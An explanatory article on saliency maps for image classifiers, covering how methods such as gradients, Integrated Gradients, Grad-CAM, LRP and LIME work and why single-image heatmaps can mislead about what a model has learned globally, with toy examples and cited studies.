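# Global explanations and single-image heatmaps: why saliency maps can mislead about what a model has learned

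## What is a heatmap, and what is a global explanation?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "wolf" or "pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, so even their developers cannot tell from the code what the label depends on. People often use a heatmap, or saliency map, to try to find out. It gives each pixel or region of one image a score, called its attribution, for its influence on the model's output. Software then overlays the scores on the image as colours.

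Medical researchers often use heatmaps. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies of AI for cancer scans from 2017 to 2024. In 305 of them, researchers explained the model only with methods applied after training, and 163 of those studies used visual methods, mainly heatmaps and similar overlays.

A heatmap describes one image, but people often take it as a description of the model. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the numbers in the map represent, which depends on what the classifier computes.

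### What an image classifier computes

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network transforms this list in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the results and usually sets negative sums to zero, an operation called ReLU. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given image. Several of the methods below were designed for convolutional networks, in which the early layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs.

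The last layer produces one number per class, the class score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a convolutional network that had learned from 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and gave 1000 scores for every image. A step called softmax turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

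Explanations usually start from the score, because the probability of "wolf" can rise merely because the score for "husky" has fallen.

The gradient of a score is a list of rates of change, one for each input number. Each rate is how fast the score would change if that number rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole list. In a linear model, where $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the gradient is the weights $w_c$ for every image, so one image is enough to describe the entire model. A deep network is not linear, and its gradient can differ a lot from one photograph of a wolf to the next.

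### The main kinds of heatmap

The plain-gradient heatmap uses these rates of change directly. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient for each pixel and kept the largest of its three colour values:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column, and $k$ runs over the colours. A small change to a bright pixel would change the class score a lot. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall. It also doesn't show the effect of large changes, such as removing the animal.

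That last limitation can make a plain gradient miss a feature that matters. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the example of a one-input function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output could only have risen from 0 to 1 because of $x$.

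Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, for images usually an all-black picture, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the toy case, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For any network that is smooth enough, the attributions add up to the difference between the output on the image and the output on the baseline. A bright pixel in the heatmap therefore accounts for a large share of the difference between the model's output on this image and its output on a black one. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that is black in the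 image always gets an attribution of zero, even if the model depends on its being black.

The straight line is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that other paths give attributions that add up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the features on. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley-Shubik splits it equally between the two inputs. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. The methods disagree even though the function is completely known, so two heatmaps can differ without anyone having made an error.

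Grad-CAM works with the feature maps inside a convolutional network instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, where activations tend to respond to things like object parts but still have a position in the image. The method first finds how strongly each feature map pushes the class score $y^c$, by averaging the gradient over all $Z$ cells of the map:

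$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds the feature maps together with these weights and sets everything negative to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

A bright region is a place where the active features, on balance, raise the score for the class. The final ReLU removes evidence against the class because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only positive influence. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the object. For VGG and AlexNet, two widely used networks of the time, the map is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches to the size of the photograph. This stretching produces the smooth blobs familiar from medical papers, and their edges carry little information.

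Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a classifier's output backward through the network to the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats that output as a quantity of "relevance". In the basic rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels. A pixel with high positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and one with negative relevance counts as evidence against it. Different rules can conserve the total and still produce different maps, so the method is a family of rules. Bach and colleagues constructed one such rule that gives every pixel the same sign as the output, which is seldom realistic. Sundararajan and colleagues also objected that two networks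 with identical outputs for every possible image can receive different maps, because the rules depend on how the network is wired.

Perturbation methods need no gradient at all. They change the image and watch the output. In the simplest version, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), a patch covers one part of the image after another, and a part matters if the score falls when the patch hides it. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, is more elaborate. It proceeds as follows:

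- Cut the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
- Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and run the classifier on all of them.
- Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, with more weight on copies that are close to the original.

LIME highlights a patch if showing it, rather than greying it out, raises the output in this linear approximation. When Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, the highlighted patches included the fretboard, which makes the mistake look fairly sensible. But LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction for which no patch is responsible. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a broader worry about perturbation, that a picture with parts removed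 may be unlike anything in the training data and the score may drop for that reason alone.

So brightness means sensitivity to small changes in one map and a share of the output in another, and the colours don't help much in telling them apart. In a single figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, the evidence for a class is red in the Grad-CAM pictures and blue in the covering-patch pictures next to them.

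### Three questions about a model

Someone looking at a heatmap for a photograph of a wolf may want to know why the model gave its output for that photograph, what the model relies on to recognise wolves in general, or, if they are deciding whether to use the model, whether it will fail on new photographs. Every method above addresses only the first question.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that researchers have never agreed on what question a saliency map is meant to help answer. They mostly distinguish between questions about a single image, such as "why husky?", "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "why dog?". Fur texture might separate a husky from a shih-tzu but have no bearing on why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. Moving from one image to the whole model is a larger step. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough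 to act on it from trusting a model to behave well enough in general to deploy it. They considered an explanation of a single prediction insufficient for the second kind of trust.

A local explanation describes how a model behaves on one input, while a global explanation describes how it behaves over a whole class or dataset. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) makes much the same distinction, with a local explanation holding for one data point and its neighbours and a global one for most data points in a class. The paper gives the example of heatmaps for two cats, where the ears are brighter in one than in the other. Neither map shows how important ears are for the class "cat", and somebody would have to go through many more pictures by hand to find out. The paper's own global method uses concept activation vectors, which are directions in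 a layer's activations that stand for a concept such as stripes.

Even among similar images, a heatmap can apply to only a few. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

A global explanation also doesn't establish why a model labelled a particular image as it did, at least under the definition that Kim and colleagues use. A model that relies on stripes for most zebras may still have labelled a particular zebra by the grass around it. *Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based on Visual Explanation in Digestive Endoscopy* defines a global explanation more strictly, as one that identifies features that contribute across all instances. Few statements about a large network that are short enough to be useful would meet that standard.

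Simonyan and colleagues drew this distinction in the 2013 paper that introduced their heatmap method. The paper also describes a second technique, which starts from a blank image and adjusts it to make the score for a class as high as possible, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. The resulting picture shows something of what the network has learned about the class, without reference to any particular photograph. They noted that the heatmap, in contrast, is specific to one image.

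Some medical studies use "global" in a different sense. *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment on reading chest X-rays in which the "local" explanation marked a region of the image and the "global" one showed the physician similar images from previous cases. By the definitions above, showing similar cases is a local explanation, since the selection depends on the patient. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review of what health professionals want from such systems, also lists similar cases under local explainability. Fotopoulos and colleagues put them in a separate category, "explanations by example", but describe the methods they found there as local. A result that favours "local" over "global" explanations in an experiment like the RSNA's therefore compares marked regions with example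 images, and does not show whether physicians would benefit from knowing how the model behaves over a whole class.

### Shortcuts, and the wolf in the snow

Whether a model will fail on new images depends largely on whether it relies on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model.

The standard example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately built a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the activations these photographs produced in an early layer of Inception. When tested on 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever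 the animal's colour, position or pose.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the model, and 12 named snow or the background as a feature it might be using. After seeing the same ten pictures with LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow.

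The result is encouraging, but it came from unusually favorable conditions and doesn't prove that a heatmap reveals what a model has learned, though people often cite it as proof. The students saw ten explanations, including two for errors that separated the effect of the snow from that of the animal. The model also had one dominant shortcut that was large, visible and easy to name. The same students answered twice, and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may not be due to the explanations. The evidence that this classifier generally predicts "wolf" when there is snow comes from the 60 test photographs, while the explanation of the misclassified husky shows only that patches of snow raised the "wolf" output in that picture.

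Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have fitted the original data equally well, so testing on similar images can't show which rule a network has learned.

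Real cases are similar. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

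Even a correct global explanation is not enough to predict whether a model will fail. If we know that a model relies on snow to identify wolves, we also need to know where the next photographs will come from. If every wolf in them stands in snow and no husky does, relying on snow does no harm. Lipton discusses a subtler case, in which a model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was accurate for the hospital records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

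### Faithfulness

All of this assumes that the heatmap is right about its own image. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An image heatmap can easily have one without the other. The classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on the snow around a husky, so a map highlighting the snow was faithful, even though it looks wrong to anyone who expects the model to use the animal. A map highlighting the muzzle would have looked plausible but been badly misleading.

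Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows the true reasons for a model's output, so researchers test it indirectly. For example, they delete the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap to see whether the model's score falls, or scramble the model's weights to see whether the heatmap changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes validating such measures as still an open problem, because each depends on its own assumptions and they can give different results.

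A heatmap's faithfulness is also separate from its scope. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap of the husky on snow would show only that snow raised the "wolf" score in that photograph, not what the model does with a wolf on grass.

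## Why are different parts of the same object highlighted in different images?

In the example from Kim and colleagues, the ears are bright in the heatmap of one cat and dimmer in the heatmap of another. The two maps are compatible with several explanations, which imply very different things about how important ears are for the label "cat". The model may have relied on ears much less for the second cat, or that cat's ears may be out of view. The model may also accept either ears or whiskers, and the whiskers were clearer in the second picture. The difference could also be noise, or the software may have given the same number a different colour in each map.

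### Pose and occlusion

Heatmaps can highlight different parts of the same kind of object because different parts are visible in each photograph. If one photograph shows a cat's ears and another shows a cat with its head tucked under a paw, the second heatmap will be bright somewhere else, even if ears are the strongest evidence the model can use. The model may still treat both cats in exactly the same way.

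Rotating or distorting a picture can also change what the model uses. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes cases where this shifted a classifier's focus to irrelevant background or to another object. In other cases it describes, the focus stayed on the same region but the classifier still failed, for example by labelling a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker. So two maps can highlight the same part even when the model's predictions differ.

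### When either part is enough

Suppose both cats face the camera and all their features are visible. The maps can still disagree if the model treats two parts as substitutes. Take a toy model that measures how clearly the ears and the whiskers show, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the larger number as its score:

$$\text{score} = \max(\text{ears}, \text{whiskers})$$

The table gives the attributions for two cats. The Shapley values start from a baseline of zero for both parts.

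| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ears, whiskers | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.8 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gradient for ears, whiskers | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Shapley values for ears, whiskers | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.55 |

For the first cat, a slight change in the whiskers doesn't affect the score, because the ears have the higher value. The gradient therefore attributes the whole score to the ears, and for the second cat it attributes the whole score to the whiskers. Integrated Gradients has the same problem. The ears have the higher value at every point on the straight line from zero to the first cat, so they get the full 0.9 and the whiskers get nothing.

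Shapley values average each part's contribution over both orders in which the parts can be added. For the first cat, if the ears are added first, they raise the score from 0 to 0.9 and the whiskers then add nothing. If the whiskers are added first, they raise the score to 0.6 and the ears add the remaining 0.3. The averages are 0.6 for the ears and 0.3 for the whiskers. The same calculation for the second cat gives 0.25 for the ears and 0.55 for the whiskers. Shapley values are more informative than the gradient because they give both parts some credit in both pictures, but the ears still look more important in the first picture and the whiskers in the second.

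The model follows one rule throughout, and neither map shows it. A different rule would give the first cat the same Shapley values. If the model added two thirds of the ears to half of the whiskers, the ears would contribute 0.6 and the whiskers 0.3, for the same total of 0.9. Covering the ears would lower the score to 0.3 under this adding rule but only to 0.6 under the real one, because the model would then rely on the whiskers.

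### How often does a real network have alternatives?

Real networks do sometimes behave like the toy model. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and looked for small groups of patches that were enough for the classifier by themselves. They called a group $N$ a minimal sufficient explanation if the classifier kept at least 90% of its original confidence when it saw only those patches, and no smaller group within $N$ achieved this:

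$$f_c(N) \geq 0.9\, f_c(x), \qquad f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(x) \ \text{ for every smaller } n \subset N$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ for the full picture. The method blacks out or heavily blurs the remaining patches. Checking every group would take far too long, so the search starts from the brightest patches in a heatmap, adds one patch at a time and keeps only the most promising groups.

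They ran this search on the convolutional network VGG, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For about 80% of the images, ten or fewer patches were enough. Ten patches cover about a fifth of the picture. In one picture of a goldfinch, three different regions each led VGG to predict "goldfinch" with high confidence, including regions that two ordinary heatmaps had left dim.

It is less clear how common such alternatives are. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image and say two is the most common number, but another table in the same paper gives 79% of images only one region, so these figures can't all be right. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, later tested the convolutional network ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet pictures, again with a 90% confidence requirement and no overlap.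 The search of Shitole and colleagues found more than one sufficient region in about 30% of the pictures, and Chockler and colleagues' own search found more than one in 48%. That 48% rose to 92% when a region only had to produce the same top label, at any confidence. So alternatives are common, but the number found depends heavily on the search and on what counts as "enough".

Also, a region is "enough" only when the rest of the picture is masked. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a small region was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a young newt. A sufficient region shows what the classifier can do with that region alone, which may differ from what it did with the whole picture.

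Finding several sufficient regions in one image can reveal problems that a single heatmap would miss. In one photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket", Chockler and colleagues found three such regions. Two included part of the racket, but the third contained part of the player's shorts and no racket. The network was slightly more confident in the label from the shorts region (0.25) than from either racket region (about 0.23).

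Shitole and colleagues show the alternatives together in a structured attention graph. At the top are up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Below each region are versions of it with successively more patches removed, each marked with the classifier's confidence. In one example, VGG labelled a picture of a seashore "shopping cart" because of a fence. Its confidence in that label was more than 83% for the fence with its reflection and 52% for the fence alone, while the reflection was not enough by itself.

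They also tested whether these graphs help people understand a classifier better. For each of ten pictures, sixty students in three groups chose which of two partly covered versions the classifier would score higher. Guessing would give 5 correct answers on average. Students with the graph averaged 8.6, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 5.4 for those with heatmaps from a method called I-GOS. The comparison favours the graph somewhat, because it shows the classifier's confidence for partly covered pictures, which is very close to what the questions asked. Still, the students with heatmaps did little better than chance at predicting the effect of covering parts of a picture, even though they had the map for that same picture.

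Networks also differ in how they use alternatives. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) applied the same kind of search to 13 models on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. It then removed patches from the sufficient regions and counted how many of the reduced regions kept at least half of the original confidence. VGG19 had about 330 such regions per picture and ResNet50 about 297. The newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T had about 5,360, and Swin-T, a transformer (a network that relates distant patches directly), had about 7,268.

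Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks behave more like a logical OR between small groups of parts. Each group is enough for the model to classify the image, but confidence falls quickly if the group loses a patch. ConvNeXt and most transformers combine evidence from many parts, so losing one patch lowers their confidence only a little. Some of the difference between models could come from region size, since larger regions can be reduced in more ways. One comparison largely avoids this problem. When the researchers changed how a version of ConvNeXt rescales its activations, from layer normalisation to batch normalisation, the number and size of its sufficient regions hardly changed, but the number of reduced regions fell from about 3,090 to 673.

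This suggests that maps of an OR-like network should jump from part to part more often, as in the toy example, while maps of a network that combines evidence should change more gradually. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this directly, and they caution that the differences are averages, so any of the networks may use either strategy on a particular picture.

### Noise

Sometimes the map changes even though the picture hardly does. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added random noise to a picture in tiny steps, keeping it too faint for a person to notice. Their Inception network classified every version correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated widely as the noise increased. The gradient of a network built from ReLUs can jump because the slope of each ReLU switches between 0 and 1 when its input crosses zero.

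Such a jump may mean little, as the toy model shows. If the ears measure 0.71 and the whiskers 0.70, the gradient attributes the whole score to the ears. A slight change in the lighting could swap the two numbers. The score would still be 0.71, but the gradient would now attribute all of it to the whiskers. The gradient is correct both times. Shapley values would barely change, from 0.36 and 0.35 to 0.35 and 0.36, so how much a map changes between similar images depends partly on the method.

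The remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed is to add random noise to the picture many times, make a map for each copy and average the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Averaging more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The averaged maps look cleaner, but the researchers judged them only by eye. They acknowledge that the scattered bright pixels might accurately show what the network does, in which case averaging would remove real information.

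Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, measured how much maps change under ordinary alterations. They rotated, shifted, resized and recoloured 391 photographs that ResNet50 had classified correctly, and correlated the new maps with the original ones after lining them up. They then divided the stability of the maps by the stability of the predicted probability, so a result below 1 means that the maps changed more than the predictions did. Here are some of the results:

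| Method | Brightness | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.468 | 0.127 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 |
| Most stable variant of layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.923 | 0.796 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.819 |

The plain gradient can produce a very different map when a picture of the same cat is tilted slightly, so a difference between the maps for two cats means little. Training the network on more heavily altered pictures had almost no effect on this.

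Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did poorly when Tětková and Hansen blacked out the pixels it ranked highest. They cite earlier work which found that it partly reconstructs the image and depends little on the model, a failure that tests with randomised weights can expose. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of a detector for AI-generated images, included control maps that ignore the image. Slight noise reordered the pixels almost arbitrarily in the gradient-based maps, but the control maps, which are useless as explanations, were perfectly stable.

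Maps from separately trained copies of a model can also differ, even if the training runs differed only in their random starting point (*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025)). Features that usually occur together, such as ears and whiskers, may make this worse. In simulations with non-image data, rankings of features became less stable as the features became more correlated (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026)).

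### Why brightness is not comparable between maps

Software often scales each map so that its largest value gets the strongest colour. This makes each map easy to read, but brightness can't be compared between maps. Suppose the ears of two cats both have an attribution of 0.30, but the whiskers have 0.15 in one picture and 0.60 in the other. The ears will get the strongest colour in the first picture and a weaker one in the second, even though their attribution is the same.

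| | Attribution | Brightness on the map's own scale | Brightness on a shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1, ears | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cat 1, whiskers | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Cat 2, ears | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cat 2, whiskers | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When each map is scaled separately, the first cat's ears look twice as bright as the second cat's, although they contributed the same amount. This scaling alone could produce the two maps that Kim and colleagues describe. It can also hide a real difference, because the two maps would look identical if every attribution in one picture were ten times larger than in the other.

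In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they explained a network that detects diseased and damaged barley grains. They recommend using one scale for the whole set of maps. Its upper end should be the 99th percentile of all the values, because if the maximum is used, a few extreme pixels can make everything else look blank. Smilkov and colleagues had seen maps turn almost entirely black for this reason.

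Scaling each heatmap separately can even make a feature appear where there is none. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which introduces a way to draw heatmaps for a chosen concept, includes a test on 200 pictures with an added tag and 200 without it. When each map had its own scale, the maps for "tag" lit up far more on pictures that had no tag, because the largest value in a map appears bright even if it is tiny.

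Rescaling each map is fine for comparing methods on one image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of heatmap methods, rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 because the methods produce numbers of very different sizes and the benchmark is about where the high values lie. But rescaling removes the information needed to compare the heatmap values on two cats' ears in different images.

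### Do people see the same part highlighted?

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) tested how consistent people find the heatmaps for different images of the same class. They trained the convolutional network VGG-16 to recognise 200 bird species, with 73% accuracy. Each question showed five correctly classified pictures of one species with their heatmaps, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the maps focused on the same or similar parts of the bird. Each survey had 24 questions and about 20 to 25 responses, from people who knew machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

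FullGrad, which also uses gradients from the intermediate layers, had the highest average rating at 4.51. Grad-CAM had the lowest at 3.22, followed by DeepLIFT at 3.36. The other six methods were between 3.71 and 3.92. So people mostly saw some agreement, and they saw a lot for FullGrad.

The ratings varied a lot between methods applied to the same kind of network, so this is not evidence that the network relies on the same part each time.

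A broad map that covers most of the bird will look consistent across images whatever the network uses. Samuel and colleagues chose birds because the photographs show them in few poses, mostly perched or flying. Agreement should therefore be lower for cats photographed from every angle. Nobody checked whether covering the highlighted part changed the network's output.

Other work suggests that a network may use several combinations of parts to recognize one species. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) also used ResNet50 and found three minimal sufficient regions in a single picture of a bee-eater. When they matched body parts across pictures, different combinations accounted for different shares of the class.

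### Telling a change of evidence from noise

Some causes are easy to rule out by making both maps with the same model, method, settings and colour scale. Settings matter because LIME can give different maps for the same grain and the same network if the software divides the picture into patches differently, as Tětková and colleagues show.

The next step is to make several copies of each photograph, with faint noise or a slight shift, and compute a map for each copy. This shows how much the map changes when nothing important in the photograph does. If the brightness of the ears varies as much among copies of one cat as it does between the two cats, the difference between the cats is not evidence of anything. If it varies much less, the difference is probably not noise, although a stable map can still be wrong. For the same reason, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature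 Attribution* (2026) recommends using its own noise measures only alongside tests of faithfulness.

The most direct test is to change the picture and watch the score. It is important to cover the parts together as well as separately. For the first cat in the toy example, the two rules that gave identical Shapley values now come apart:

| Covered part | Drop in score, larger-number rule | Drop in score, adding rule |
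|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the adding rule, the separate drops add up to the joint drop. Under the larger-number rule, they add up to only 0.3 because each part can substitute for the other. Someone who covered only the whiskers would conclude that the model ignores them.

With real photographs, a grey patch over the ears may confuse the network. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided this by generating pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. They could redraw any bird without its beak, and they included birds with missing parts in the training data so that the network was used to them. They then compared the importance each method gave to a part with the drop in the score when that part was missing. Across 24 combinations of networks and methods, the explanations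 tended to find the important areas but were unreliable about which of them mattered more. Even within one picture, then, ears that are highlighted more brightly than whiskers may not have mattered more to the network.

This comparison removes one part at a time, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the network handles each part separately, which may not be true. Testing all 32 combinations of five parts would be feasible, but the 49 patches that Shitole and colleagues used have about 563 trillion combinations, so their search has to rely on a heatmap to decide where to start.

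## What can an accurate heatmap still not tell you about the model?

Suppose a heatmap passes all the tests at the end of the last section, so that every bright region of the picture did raise the score by the amount shown. The heatmap would still leave out much of how the model works, including some of how it handled that picture.

### Where, but not what

A heatmap could show the same bright patch on a bird's head whether the network responds to the red of the feathers, their texture, the shape of the beak or heads in general.

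*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) introduces a way to trace separate concepts through a network and uses birds to explain why that might be useful. Ordinary heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps for different species look almost identical. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows two heatmaps of one photograph, one for the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Both could be accurate, because any faint evidence the network finds for a flute has to come from somewhere in the picture, and the dog may be the only thing in it with much detail.

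Two photographs can produce similar heatmaps even when the network processes them very differently. In *Rethinking interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) give the hypothetical example of a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne, whose maps may be similar if their silhouettes are.

Some methods show part of what the model responds to within a region. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) produces a separate map for each colour, which is useful for road signs, where colour carries much of the meaning. But this only works for properties that somebody thought to vary. Colour maps for the bird would not separate texture from shape.

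### Properties with no location, and features that are missing

Contrast, lighting and blur are properties of the whole picture, so a heatmap can't show them by highlighting regions. The sepia tone of the photographs mentioned earlier is another example. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that maps may even lead people to give such properties less weight, because they make other features so easy to see. If a network misses horses in dark photographs, someone studying the maps could conclude that the errors have to do with the horses' legs rather than the lighting.

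When the network in that study failed to detect an animal, the map usually highlighted very little and could not show which feature the network would have needed to detect it.

A network can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Irish setter. A classifier may recognise the breed partly by its snout and feet, and partly by the absence of another breed's snout, such as a Sussex spaniel's. A neuron that gets positive input from setter features and negative input from spaniel features is most active when the first are present and the second are missing. A heatmap of a setter photograph can't highlight the spaniel snout, because the snout isn't in the picture.

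The researchers checked this on a small network they built by hand, so that the right answer was known. The network responds to rightward movement and subtracts any leftward movement. A standard map for a rightward-moving pattern showed the rightward movement but not the subtraction. The subtraction appeared only when they computed the map for the same output on a pattern that moved both ways, where the leftward part received a negative attribution.

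For photographs, they likewise suggest computing the map for "Irish setter" on pictures of other breeds and looking for negative values. The method must keep the sign of each value, which the plain-gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues doesn't do. Hesse and colleagues add that a negative value alone doesn't guarantee that the network uses the absence of a feature, because attributions can be noisy.

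### Two models with the same map

Even if the features in the bright regions have clear names, a heatmap can fit more than one model. In the cat example from the previous section, one model uses only the ears as its score, and the other uses the ears or the whiskers, whichever are clearer. In the first picture, the ears measure 0.9 and the whiskers 0.6.

| | Ears only | Ears or whiskers |
|---|---|---|
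| Score for cat 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gradient for ears, whiskers | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients for ears, whiskers | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0 |
| Score for cat 1 with the ears hidden | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score for cat 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both maps are correct and identical. You can tell the models apart only by hiding the ears or trying another cat. Shapley values would distinguish these two models, but they can also be the same for different models, as with the adding rule described earlier.

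How much a map tells you therefore depends on which models were possible before you saw it. If you already knew that the model used either the ears alone or the whiskers alone, the gradient for the first cat would show you which. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. It starts with all the functions that the model might be, keeps those that give the right output for the input, and then keeps only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step leaves a less complex set of functions, where complexity means how well the set can fit random labels.

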